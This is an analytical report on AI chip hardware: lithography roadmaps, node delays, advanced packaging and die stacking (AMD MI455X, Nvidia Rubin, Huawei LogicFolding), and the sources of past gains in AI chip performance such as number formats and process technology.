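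The drawbacks are price and a smaller printed area. Digitimes puts the cost of one machine at up to $400 million. Its lens shrinks the pattern on the mask, the plate that carries the circuit design, fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, while older machines shrink it fourfold in both. A standard 6-inch mask therefore prints an area of about 400 square millimetres instead of 800.

This is a particular problem for AI processors, which often fill the whole 800 square millimetres. Designers would have to split each one into smaller dies or join two exposures precisely, a technique called stitching that Intel offers its customers. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, want to solve the problem with 12-inch masks (TSMC, 2026). They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to use the masks in production by 2033.

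Intel was the first to adopt High-NA machines, and by September 2026 it had put more than a million wafers through them, including those used for machine tests and research. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel now uses the machines for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, which it makes on 18A. Intel can also print those layers on ordinary EUV machines, with matching yields. Panther Lake therefore shows that High-NA machines can work in a factory, but they don't make these chips any denser. Intel's 14A will be a better test of High-NA.

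TSMC held back from High-NA because of its cost, and plans to make A13 and A12 without it. In September 2026 it committed to using the machines in volume from 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls this a major shift after years in which TSMC played down their value. TrendForce quotes Wei as having already joked that TSMC had bought so many that "it would even be a bit embarrassing to say how many". In October Wei said the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030, and denied that waiting would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

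Samsung will also begin using High-NA for logic in 2030, according to van Gerven. The company plans to use it for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, by 2028 (ASML, 2026).

Imec's roadmap introduces High-NA at A14, which fits Intel's plan but not TSMC's. Since TSMC expects to reach its A14, A13 and A12 targets with existing machines, a delay to High-NA would hardly affect the supply of AI chips before 2030. Finer nodes may depend more on High-NA. For A3, imec expects that chipmakers might need another generation of machines, called Hyper-NA, with a numerical aperture of 0.75.

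### How earlier dates held up

The oldest entries in this table come from imec's roadmap of 2022, and the others from announcements by the foundries.

| Promise | Earlier date | Outcome, or current date |
|---|---|---|
| imec: 2nm node with nanosheets | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| imec: A7 | About 2030 | 2033–34 |
| imec: first CFETs | About 2032 | About 2033 |
| imec: A2 | 2036 | 2041–43 |
| Intel: 20A | 2024 | Cancelled |
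| Intel: 18A | 2025 | About the end of 2025 |
| Intel: High-NA in manufacturing | 2025 | July 2026 |
| Samsung: SF1.4 | 2027 | 2029 |
| TSMC: N2 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 |
| TSMC: A16 | Second half of 2026 | Last quarter of 2026, if on time |

Imec's most distant dates have slipped the most. Between 2022 and 2026, its date for the A2 node moved back five years, from 2036 to 2041. In February 2023 imec still expected a new node every two to two and a half years. Chipmakers now take about three years, with smaller updates in between.

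The date for CFETs has moved much less, because imec now plans to introduce them at an earlier node. In 2022 it expected nanosheets and forksheets to last through A7 and CFETs to follow at A5. It now expects CFETs at A7, which it has also pushed back. Imec was therefore more accurate about when CFETs would be ready than about which node would use them, though that could still change, since its chief executive reportedly now expects commercial CFETs only in 2036.

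On the 2022 schedule, A7 would have arrived by around 2030. Foundries now plan to be making A14 and its variants then. Based on imec's current dimensions, A7 would be 1.5 times as dense as A14.

Foundries have a mixed record too. Intel cancelled 20A, and its first High-NA production came at least half a year later than ASML (2022) had announced. Samsung postponed SF1.4 to focus on improving yields at its existing nodes, according to TrendForce. Yields were still a problem in spring 2026, when the press reported that between about 55% and just over 60% of its 2nm chips worked.

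TSMC met its date for N2, although the forecast quoted by TrendForce (2025) dates from October 2025, at most eleven weeks before the deadline. A14, which TSMC announced in 2025, will be a harder test. A year after the announcement, Wei said that risk production was on schedule for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

A missed date would make little difference to AI compute in this decade. If A13 slipped by a year, chips made in 2029 would miss a 6% gain in density. A delay to A14 would matter more, but Tom's Hardware expects volume production to start only in late 2028 and the main increase in output to come in 2029. If A14 sells as slowly at first as N2 did, it will make up a small part of TSMC's output until late 2029 at the earliest. TSMC is still adding 3nm factories, including two planned for 2028, so it evidently expects strong demand for older nodes for years.

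### Whether TSMC has delayed A16

When TSMC first announced A16, it promised production in the second half of 2026 (South China Morning Post, *TSMC says 'A16' tech to arrive in 2026*). In April 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC had moved volume production to 2027, and TrendForce repeated the claim.

Later evidence favours the original date. Three weeks after that report, B.Z. Tien, a TSMC vice president, said that A16 was still on track for the second half of 2026, according to Chang and Chao. In August two Taiwanese newspapers reported that TSMC had finished developing and validating the process and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. 李 cites one, and 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, cites the other. As of 11 November, A16 was still targeted for 2026 and had earned no revenue (Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*).

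The evidence therefore best supports a start in the last quarter of 2026, though TSMC has not confirmed that production has begun. Starting then rather than in 2027 makes little difference to the supply of AI chips. N2 accounted for 3% of wafer revenue two quarters after the one in which it entered volume production. If A16 follows the same pattern, it will reach 3% in the second quarter of 2027.

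### Why A7 has two dates

Imec's May 2026 roadmap puts A7 in 2033, but the chart that Mujtaba describes puts it in 2034. Both start with A14 in 2028 and reach A7 two nodes later, but the nodes are two and a half years apart on the May roadmap and three years apart on the other chart. The gap widens with each node, so A2 appears in about 2041 on the May roadmap and 2043 on the other chart.

Mujtaba adds that the years on the second chart mark the end of development, not the start of production. This makes little difference for nodes that foundries have already scheduled. The chart gives 2025 for N2 and 2028 for A14, the same years TSMC started volume production of N2 and plans to start it for A14.

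The 2034 date fits the industry's recent pace better than the other, since TSMC needs about three years to get from N2 to A14. Both dates depend on A14 and A10 arriving on time, so a delay to either node would probably delay A7 too.

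## Stacked chips and larger packages in AI products

AI chips already use stacked dies, but they are very unlikely to use stacked transistors before 2030. The packages that hold the dies are growing quickly. TSMC plans to make its largest CoWoS package about 2.5 times bigger between 2026 and 2028, while the step from N2 to A14 increases its transistor density by only about 20%. But a larger package also uses more wafers.

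### How chips connect inside a package

An AI processor needs thousands of connections to its memory, far more than a circuit board has room for. The original version of CoWoS, CoWoS-S, provides this wiring through a single silicon interposer under all the dies. Large packages need an interposer bigger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* explains that the newer CoWoS-L instead uses small pieces of silicon, placed only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring.

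HBM is fast because each stack has a very wide connection to the processor. In AMD's newest AI chip, the MI455X, each stack has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 7.6 billion bits per second, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026). That gives each of the chip's twelve stacks a bandwidth of 1.95 terabytes per second (TB/s).

Dies that sit on top of each other need joints between them, and the spacing of the joints determines how finely engineers can divide a circuit between two dies. The number of joints per square millimetre is one divided by the square of the spacing, so joints ten times closer together are a hundred times as dense. The first three spacings in this table come from More Than Moore, and the last two from an article by the head of Huawei's chip business, He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*

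| Type of joint | Spacing (micrometres) | Joints per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps | 50 | 400 |
| Copper pillars | 20 | 2,500 |
| Hybrid bonding, current commercial chips | 9 | 12,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, Huawei's 2026 phone chip | 1.5 | 440,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, Huawei's goal within three years | 0.72 | 1.9 million |

Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without solder. Each die or wafer has a very flat surface of insulator with copper pads set into it. The factory aligns the two surfaces, presses them together and heats them. The insulators bond to each other, and the copper pads expand until they fuse.

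Factories can bond individual dies onto a wafer or bond two whole wafers together. If they bond individual dies, they can test them first and discard the bad ones, but according to He, the placement machines are accurate only to about a micrometre. Bonding whole wafers allows finer spacing between connections, but it joins each die to the one opposite, whether or not both work.

Short links save energy because they have less capacitance to charge. Ho and colleagues found a wire capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, at which charging a 1mm wire to 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules. A vertical link of 10 micrometres would need a hundredth of that. The joint and the circuits that drive it add some capacitance, so the real saving is smaller.

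Reading memory can use a large share of an AI chip's power. The MI355X, AMD's top AI chip of 2025, reads memory at up to 8 TB/s and draws 1,400 watts, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025 AMD boosts Infinity Fabric* (2025). At about 5 picojoules per bit, reading at full speed would take 320 watts, nearly a quarter of the total. The MI455X has 2.9 times the bandwidth, so reading at full speed would take more than 900 watts unless its newer memory needs less energy per bit.

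Stacking also removes a geometric limit on memory bandwidth. HBM beside a processor connects through the processor's edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge length, so memory bandwidth grows more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI explains that memory bonded above or below the processor can connect across its whole face, so bandwidth can grow as fast as the area does.

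### The layers of AMD's MI455X

AMD has stacked dies in its AI chips since the MI300 of 2023. AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026, and ServeTheHome expected the first systems to ship in the fourth quarter. From top to bottom, the package contains:

1. Eight compute dies made on TSMC's N2 process, which do the arithmetic. Each has 34 processing blocks, of which AMD switches on 32, so a die with one or two faulty blocks is still usable.
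2. Two larger dies made on N3P, a 3nm process. Each lies under four compute dies and contains 96 megabytes of cache, the memory controllers and the network that connects the parts of the chip.
3. A CoWoS-L base. It connects the two larger dies to each other, to twelve HBM4 stacks and to two more N3P dies, which handle communication with other chips.

Hybrid bonding attaches the compute dies to the dies below, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly*. The stack therefore has only one compute layer, with cache and wiring underneath. This is easier to build than two compute layers and keeps the hottest dies on top, closest to the cooler.

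Bandwidth falls as data has to travel farther:

| Path | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|
| Cache to the compute dies above it | 54 |
| HBM to the processor | 23.3 |
| Between the two halves of the package | 14 |
| To other packages in the rack | 3.6 |

The last two figures include traffic in both directions. Even inside the package, distance is enough of a problem that AMD stopped letting compute dies on one half read the cache on the other half, which its two previous generations allowed. Each half now keeps its own copies of the data it needs. According to Chips and Cheese, this improves data reuse and makes the compute dies simpler to keep synchronized.

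The MI455X can perform 20.1 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 10 H100s. It has 320 billion transistors, 1.7 times as many as the MI355X. The older chip also stacked eight compute dies on two base dies, so stacking does not explain the increase. AMD moved the compute dies from a 3nm process to N2 and the base dies from a 6nm process to N3P, and added the communication dies.

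Small dies help AMD get more working silicon from each wafer, but every added bond can fail. If each of the eight compute dies bonds successfully 99% of the time, 92% of packages survive this step, compared with 78% if the success rate is 97%. ServeTheHome describes AMD's strategy as a bet that failed bonds will waste less silicon than defects in large dies would.

Stacking saves fewer advanced wafers in this generation of AMD processors. The MI355X's base dies used an old process that leading AI processors no longer needed. The MI455X's base dies use N3P, the same process as the compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin processor, so AMD's cache now takes up wafers that could have become compute dies.

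### TSMC's packages to 2029

TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of up to 5.5 reticles. Epoch AI gives the intermediate size for 2027, and the other plans come from TSMC's April 2026 announcement.

| Year | Largest package | Approximate area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 reticles | 4,400 |
| 2027 | 9.5 reticles | 7,600 |
| 2028 | 14 reticles, with about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks | 11,200 |
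| 2029 | More than 14 reticles | More than 11,200 |
| 2029 | 40 reticles (SoW-X, a "system on wafer") | 32,000 |

The 40-reticle system would cover about 45% of the area of a 300mm wafer.

The silicon in 1,400 packages of 5.5 reticles would fill only 550 packages of 14 reticles, so total compute would stay the same.

Larger packages could reduce total compute, because a fault in assembly can ruin everything in the package. If each die or memory stack has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 90% of packages with two compute dies and eight memory stacks would work. For packages with ten compute dies and twenty stacks, the share falls to 74%, so the same number of compute dies would provide 18% less compute. With a 99.9% chance of survival, the difference is about 2%. TSMC therefore has to make assembly more reliable as packages grow.

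Stacking logic on logic has the same limitation. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029. The two layers together would hold about 2.4 times as many transistors as a single N2 die of the same footprint, but each square millimetre of wafer would hold only 1.2 times as many as on N2. The connections between the two dies will be 1.8 times as dense as in TSMC's N2-on-N2 stacks, so about 25% closer together.

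A larger package helps mainly by keeping more data inside it. In the MI455X, the link between the two halves of the package carries about four times as much data as all the links to other packages. If a processor spent 30% of its time waiting for data and a better package halved the wait, the processor would finish the same work in 85% of the time, which is an 18% gain in useful compute with no extra transistors. The gain would be much smaller for work in which the processor rarely waits for data.

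Larger models also fit into a single package. SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker, has shown HBM4E stacks that hold 48 gigabytes (GB) and deliver 4 TB/s, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). Twenty stacks would hold 960GB, enough for a model with 1.9 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Nvidia's Rubin, with 288GB, has room for about 580 billion. In practice, the models would have to be smaller, because some memory must be kept free for the data they are working on.

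Memory bandwidth per die could still fall. Rubin's two compute dies share 22 TB/s, or 11 TB/s each. In a 14-reticle package, ten dies sharing twenty of those HBM4E stacks would have 8 TB/s each. Unless memory gets faster still, the larger package would hold more data close to its processors but supply each of them more slowly than Rubin does.

TSMC plans to build a version of its optical link into the package to carry data out of it, with production starting in 2026. It expects this version to be twice as power-efficient as a plug-in optical module on the circuit board, with a tenth of the delay. This could matter as much as package size for AI systems that spread a model over many processors.

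### Nvidia, AMD and Google

Nvidia has so far placed its compute dies side by side. Rubin, due in volume in the second half of 2026, combines two reticle-sized dies with HBM4. As of March 2026, Nvidia planned to follow it in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, which would have four compute dies and sixteen stacks of HBM4E, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*.

In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia had dropped the planned four-die version of Rubin Ultra over manufacturing concerns. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling, 2026) attributed those concerns to packaging. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited SemiAnalysis on problems with a large circuit board in the new rack.

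The planned memory shrank next. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described versions with as little as 192GB, compared with about 1,000GB in the original design. Wang (2026) then reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight.

The two memory reports are consistent with each other. A twelve-die HBM4 stack holds 36GB, so an eight-die stack would hold 24GB and eight of them would hold 192GB. Eight shorter HBM4E stacks would hold 256GB, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra. A shorter stack can keep the same number of data lines, so Nvidia could use a third fewer memory dies without losing bandwidth.

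| Processor | Planned date | Compute dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 8 on N2, stacked on 2 N3P dies | 432GB HBM4 | 23.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2 on N3P, side by side | 288GB HBM4 | 22 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra, March 2026 plan | 2027 | 4, side by side | 1,000GB HBM4E | 32 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra, later reports and estimates | 2027–28 | 2, side by side | About 256GB | 22–41 TB/s |
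| AMD MI500 | 2027 | Not announced | HBM4E | Not announced |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | Stacked, probably on A16 | Custom HBM | Not announced |
| AMD MI600 | 2028 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Cancelling the four-die package does not necessarily reduce total compute, but it increases traffic between packages. TSMC's roadmap gives the largest package the company expects to be able to make, but the cancellation suggests that chip designers may choose a smaller one because of assembly problems or the price of memory.

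If Nvidia follows the plan that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in March 2026, Feynman will be its first processor with stacked compute dies. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* reports that Nvidia intends to stack several GPU dies. The Next Platform is more cautious because Nvidia's roadmap mentions only die stacking, which could mean a layer of cache under the compute layer, as in AMD's design.

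The Next Platform also expects at least eight compute dies in Feynman, partly because it assumes that High-NA lithography will halve the maximum die size. That assumption looks wrong if TSMC makes the dies, since TSMC does not plan to use High-NA machines in volume before 2030. Epoch AI assumes two layers of A16 logic and calculates more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. This figure counts both layers, so each would average about 250 million per square millimetre.

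AMD's plans for the MI500 and MI600, which Günsch's *AMD Instinct und Helios* dates to 2027 and 2028, are less detailed. AMD expects the MI500 to deliver more than 2,000 times the inference throughput of the MI300X, according to 智东西's *全球首颗2nm GPU来了！苏姿丰甩出“最强AI机架”，CPU性能干翻英伟达* (2026). Faster arithmetic can explain only a small part of that gain. The MI455X has about 7.5 times the peak 8-bit compute of the MI300X, so the MI500 would need another 270-fold increase in a year to reach 2,000 times through arithmetic alone. The comparison almost certainly includes larger systems, lower precision and better software.

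Google can connect 9,216 of its TPUv7 (Ironwood) chips in one system, for a total of about 21,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 730 for a rack of 72 MI455Xs. It groups the chips into cubes of 64 and links the cubes with optical switches, which Epoch AI considers an economical way to build very large systems. How fast two chips can exchange data depends on where they are in the network, so software has to place each part of a model carefully.

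Power will also limit package size. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts with two compute dies. A package with ten dies would draw about 7,000 watts at the same power per die. AMD has specified liquid cooling for the MI455X but has not listed its power.

### Huawei's LogicFolding

Huawei has a stronger reason to stack dies than its competitors do. US export controls prevent its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at processes equivalent to 5nm or older until at least 2030. TechNode's *Huawei’s Mate 90 series expected to debut new Kirin chip this autumn* (2026) reported that Huawei's He presented an alternative at a conference in Shanghai in May 2026. Huawei calls the general idea τ (tau) scaling, after the symbol for delay, and its main technique LogicFolding.

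He argues that smaller transistors were only ever a way to make chips faster and more efficient. Much of a modern chip's delay and energy use comes from its wires, so Huawei tries to shorten the wires without shrinking the transistors. Its engineers look for the longest and busiest wires in a circuit block, divide the block between two layers of silicon, and replace those wires with vertical links a few micrometres long.

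This works only if the vertical joints are dense enough. The top layer of wiring on a typical chip has a spacing of 0.72 micrometres. If the joints are farther apart than that, signals have to travel sideways to reach them, which adds back some of the wire that folding removed. Huawei found that a spacing of 1.5 micrometres was close enough to be useful. Its first folded chip, a smartphone processor, uses this spacing and has about 50 million joints, of which 10 to 15% carry signals. Test chips for 2027 have a spacing of 1 micrometre.

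According to He, folding the chip shortened wires by 20% in typical cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths. In one block, the clock wiring was 28% shorter and needed 19,000 signal-boosting buffers instead of 43,600. At the same performance as the previous flat chip, the folded chip used 41% less power in its main processor core, 58% less in its graphics processor and 66% less in its AI processor.

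Most of the AI processor's energy saving comes from a lower voltage. Huawei cut it from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which by itself reduces the energy per operation by 58%. Shorter wires and all other changes reduce it by a further 19% or so.

Huawei could lower the voltage because it gave the AI processor four large cores instead of one large and two small ones, and ran them at a 63% lower clock speed. Power fell by 66% and power per unit of footprint by 73%, which implies that the footprint grew by about a quarter. If both layers are full, the AI processor uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as before. A flat chip with that much silicon could also run at a lower voltage, though it would be larger and have longer wires.

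### Whether folding makes a chip denser

Huawei says LogicFolding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, as large a gain as it had made in three years of shrinking transistors. The 238 million figure is the number of transistors in both layers divided by the area of one layer.

IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which includes photographs of the finished Kirin 9050 Pro, reports that each of the chip's two dies measures 120.65 square millimetres, close to the 122 square millimetres of a chip from the previous generation.

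| | Flat chip | Folded chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint (mm²) | 122 | 121 | −1% |
| Silicon used (mm²) | 122 | 241 | +98% |
| Transistors (billion) | 18.9 | 28.7 | +52% |
| Millions per mm² of footprint | 155 | 238 | +54% |
| Millions per mm² of silicon | 155 | 119 | −23% |

Density fell by the measure that matters for wafer supply. One analysis of the photographs suggests this is partly because SMIC made the second die on an older process. That also makes the comparison slightly unfair to Huawei, because older-process wafers are usually cheaper and easier to get.

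The absolute numbers are doubtful too. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, well below the 155 million that Huawei gives for its flat chip. Epoch AI and Huawei probably count transistors differently. More Than Moore finds IBM's density figures for NanoStack more believable than Huawei's.

TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* calls LogicFolding a new name for advanced packaging. It notes that engineers have proposed stacking logic for five decades, with little success because of cost and heat. The photographs partly support this view, because they show mainly logic on one die and memory on the other. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. That is closer to AMD's arrangement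 than to a processor folded in half.

However, Huawei's joints are about 36 times as dense as those in current commercial chips, which makes it possible to split individual circuits between dies. He says Huawei deliberately folded only selected paths in the first version. Qualcomm, which can buy chips from TSMC, reportedly plans to license the patents, so the technique may be useful even to companies with access to the newest nodes.

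Epoch AI expects LogicFolding to reach Huawei's Ascend AI processors only in 2030. Before then, Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 in 2026 and the Ascend 970 in 2028, but SMIC's next process increases density by only about 20%. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which require more wafers.

Large dies also make folding much harder. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work with the same density of defects. A factory that bonds whole wafers cannot pick out the good dies first, so about half of the two-layer phone chips would work but only 1 to 2% of the large ones. Huawei could use smaller dies, build in spare circuits or bond tested dies individually, but the last option would mean giving up some of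 the fine spacing that LogicFolding needs.

Huawei's density targets rise slowly from 238 million in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the flat chip's density would reach only 310 million, so the 2031 target requires denser layers or a third one. TrendForce reports that Huawei expects to use three or more layers of active circuits within the next decade.

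## Where past gains in AI chips came from

Denser nodes and stacked dies both give an AI processor more transistors. But over the past decade, AI chips have improved much faster than transistors have shrunk. Engineers achieved this mainly by simplifying the arithmetic and designing circuits specifically for it, and some of those gains will be hard to repeat.

### How fast AI chips have improved

Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The speeds in its *Machine learning hardware* database come from manufacturers' datasheets, so they are peak speeds.

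Part of this growth comes from calculating with shorter numbers. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that performance on 16-bit operations alone rose 36% a year. Dividing 1.6 by 1.36 leaves about 18% a year for shorter number formats and the tensor cores that process them. This split is rough because the two trends may not cover the same chips and years.

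Epoch AI has measured performance per dollar in two ways. The older measure used the release price of an eight-GPU server, divided by eight and adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For the newer measure, it divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. It also multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long shows no improvement.

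The newer measure has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence range of 36 to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate of roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One change of generation is too little evidence to conclude that the long-run trend has sped up.

Prices also reflect profit margins. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. This drop raised performance per dollar by 15% without any change to the chip. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Blackwell Ultra, but the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Blackwell Ultra's includes Nvidia's profit.

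Epoch AI says the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by 40% a year, which would double it every 2.1 years, but also says it doubles about every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. Its example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, a gain of 32% a year.

| Measure | Gain per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
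| Performance per chip, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Performance per chip, 16-bit only | 36% | 2.3 |
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 |
| Operations per joule | 29–40% | 2.1–2.7 |

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the company's progress by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100. Peak speed rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, about a thousandfold in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which has a peak speed of 20,000 trillion.

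| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× |
| Die area | – | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Number formats matter so much because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter, and going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it to a sixteenth. Dally's slides show that, at the 45nm node, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and 7,700 square micrometres of circuit area. An 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres, which is 18 times less energy and 27 times less area.

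Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching the numbers it needs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, perform 128 operations on small blocks of numbers with one instruction, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for the overhead. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold reduction, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

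Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can skip half of all multiplications if developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero and then retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Models without this preparation gain nothing. Without sparsity, the H100 is about 500 times as fast as the K20X.

A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Dally attributes 4 of them to number formats, 3.6 to complex instructions, 1.3 to process technology and 1 to sparsity. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) explained that he measures the contribution of process technology by performance per watt. Judging by the names, going from 28nm to 4nm would be a sevenfold improvement, but he estimates that it was threefold. The spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than threefold.

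This measure leaves out the extra space that newer processes provide. According to Nvidia, the K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase. The H100's die is about one and a half times as large, so density rose nearly eightfold, or about three doublings. Tensor cores, caches and thousands of additional multipliers all take up space, and the old process would have fit only an eighth as many transistors on the H100's die. It therefore seems fair to credit process technology with between 1.3 and 3 of the ten doublings. At the upper figure, some of the gains that Dally attributes to formats and instructions would count as gains from density.

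Dally's factors are also approximate. He says speed rose 5,000-fold between the K20X and the B200 while efficiency improved 1,250-fold, so power must have increased about fourfold. But his factors for formats, instructions, sparsity and process, which all save energy per operation, multiply to 2,400, so together they overstate the energy saving about twofold.

### From Hopper to Rubin

In his table, Dally breaks the 4.8-fold gain from Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 to the B200 into a factor of 2 from the number format, another 2 from the second die, and only 1.2 from the manufacturing process.

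This table gives more detail on Nvidia's later chips. Its operation counts exclude sparsity, and the count for Rubin is Nvidia's rating for training.

| | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Process generation | 5nm | 4nm | 3nm |
| Processor silicon (mm²) | About 800 | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Fastest number format | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
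| Operations per second in that format | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 15 × 10¹⁵ | 35 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.4 | 8 | 22 |

Blackwell Ultra performs 7.5 times as many operations per second as the H100. Doubling the silicon explains a factor of 2. Another factor of 3 comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell Ultra processes three times as fast. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from the process, the clock speed and all other design changes combined. Maximum power also doubled, from 700 to 1,400 watts. In 8-bit arithmetic, performance per watt and per square millimetre therefore rose by only about 25% in three years.

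Rubin shows more clearly how much Nvidia can gain without a shorter number format or more silicon. Its peak 4-bit speed is 2.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra, and it has 1.6 times as many transistors in about the same area. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from the design, the clock speed and probably higher power. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the tensor cores, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, in line with its transistor count.

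Transistors account for a much larger share of the gain here than in Dally's ten-year breakdown. They contributed a factor of 1.6 out of 2.3, which is more than half when measured in doublings. Since other sources of improvement are harder to repeat, progress in AI chips could depend more on density in the coming years than it did in the past decade.

### Why 4 bits is close to the limit

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced whole numbers, rounding can change a small number by up to 33%. A 4-bit floating-point format places its values closer together near zero, which reduces the maximum error to 13%. This suits neural networks because most of their weights lie near zero.

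Nvidia uses two further techniques to make 4 bits accurate enough. The first, clipping, replaces the few extreme values with a chosen maximum, so the 16 available values can lie closer together where most of the weights are. Dally says this makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6. The second technique gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage per number to 4.5 bits.

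A 2-bit number has only four possible values. With the same scale factors it would occupy 2.5 bits, which saves 44% of the memory instead of half. The additions would also shrink less than the multiplications. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit result, and a chip has to add up thousands of these without losing accuracy.

Epoch AI concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that little or no room remains below 4 bits. But Dally told the Singapore audience that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits". He said he couldn't discuss some of the methods because Nvidia plans to use them in future GPUs, but he did mention arithmetic coding, which stores common values in shorter codes and can average less than one bit per number.

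Dally knows about designs that outsiders have not seen, so Nvidia may well find another step, though he expects it to be harder than the earlier ones. Arithmetic coding would save memory and data transfer more than it would speed up the arithmetic, because a chip normally has to decode the numbers before it can multiply them.

If gains from changing number formats stopped and performance per chip grew by 36% a year instead of 60%, a chip five years from now would be about 5 times as fast as today's, rather than 10 times. Even the slower rate is not guaranteed, because past growth at a fixed number format also relied on larger chips and higher power.

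Comparisons across several chip generations can hide how much of a gain came from using smaller number formats. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The H100 cost six times as much and is about 94 times as fast when it uses 8-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones, which gives roughly the same figure. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain per dollar would be only about eightfold.

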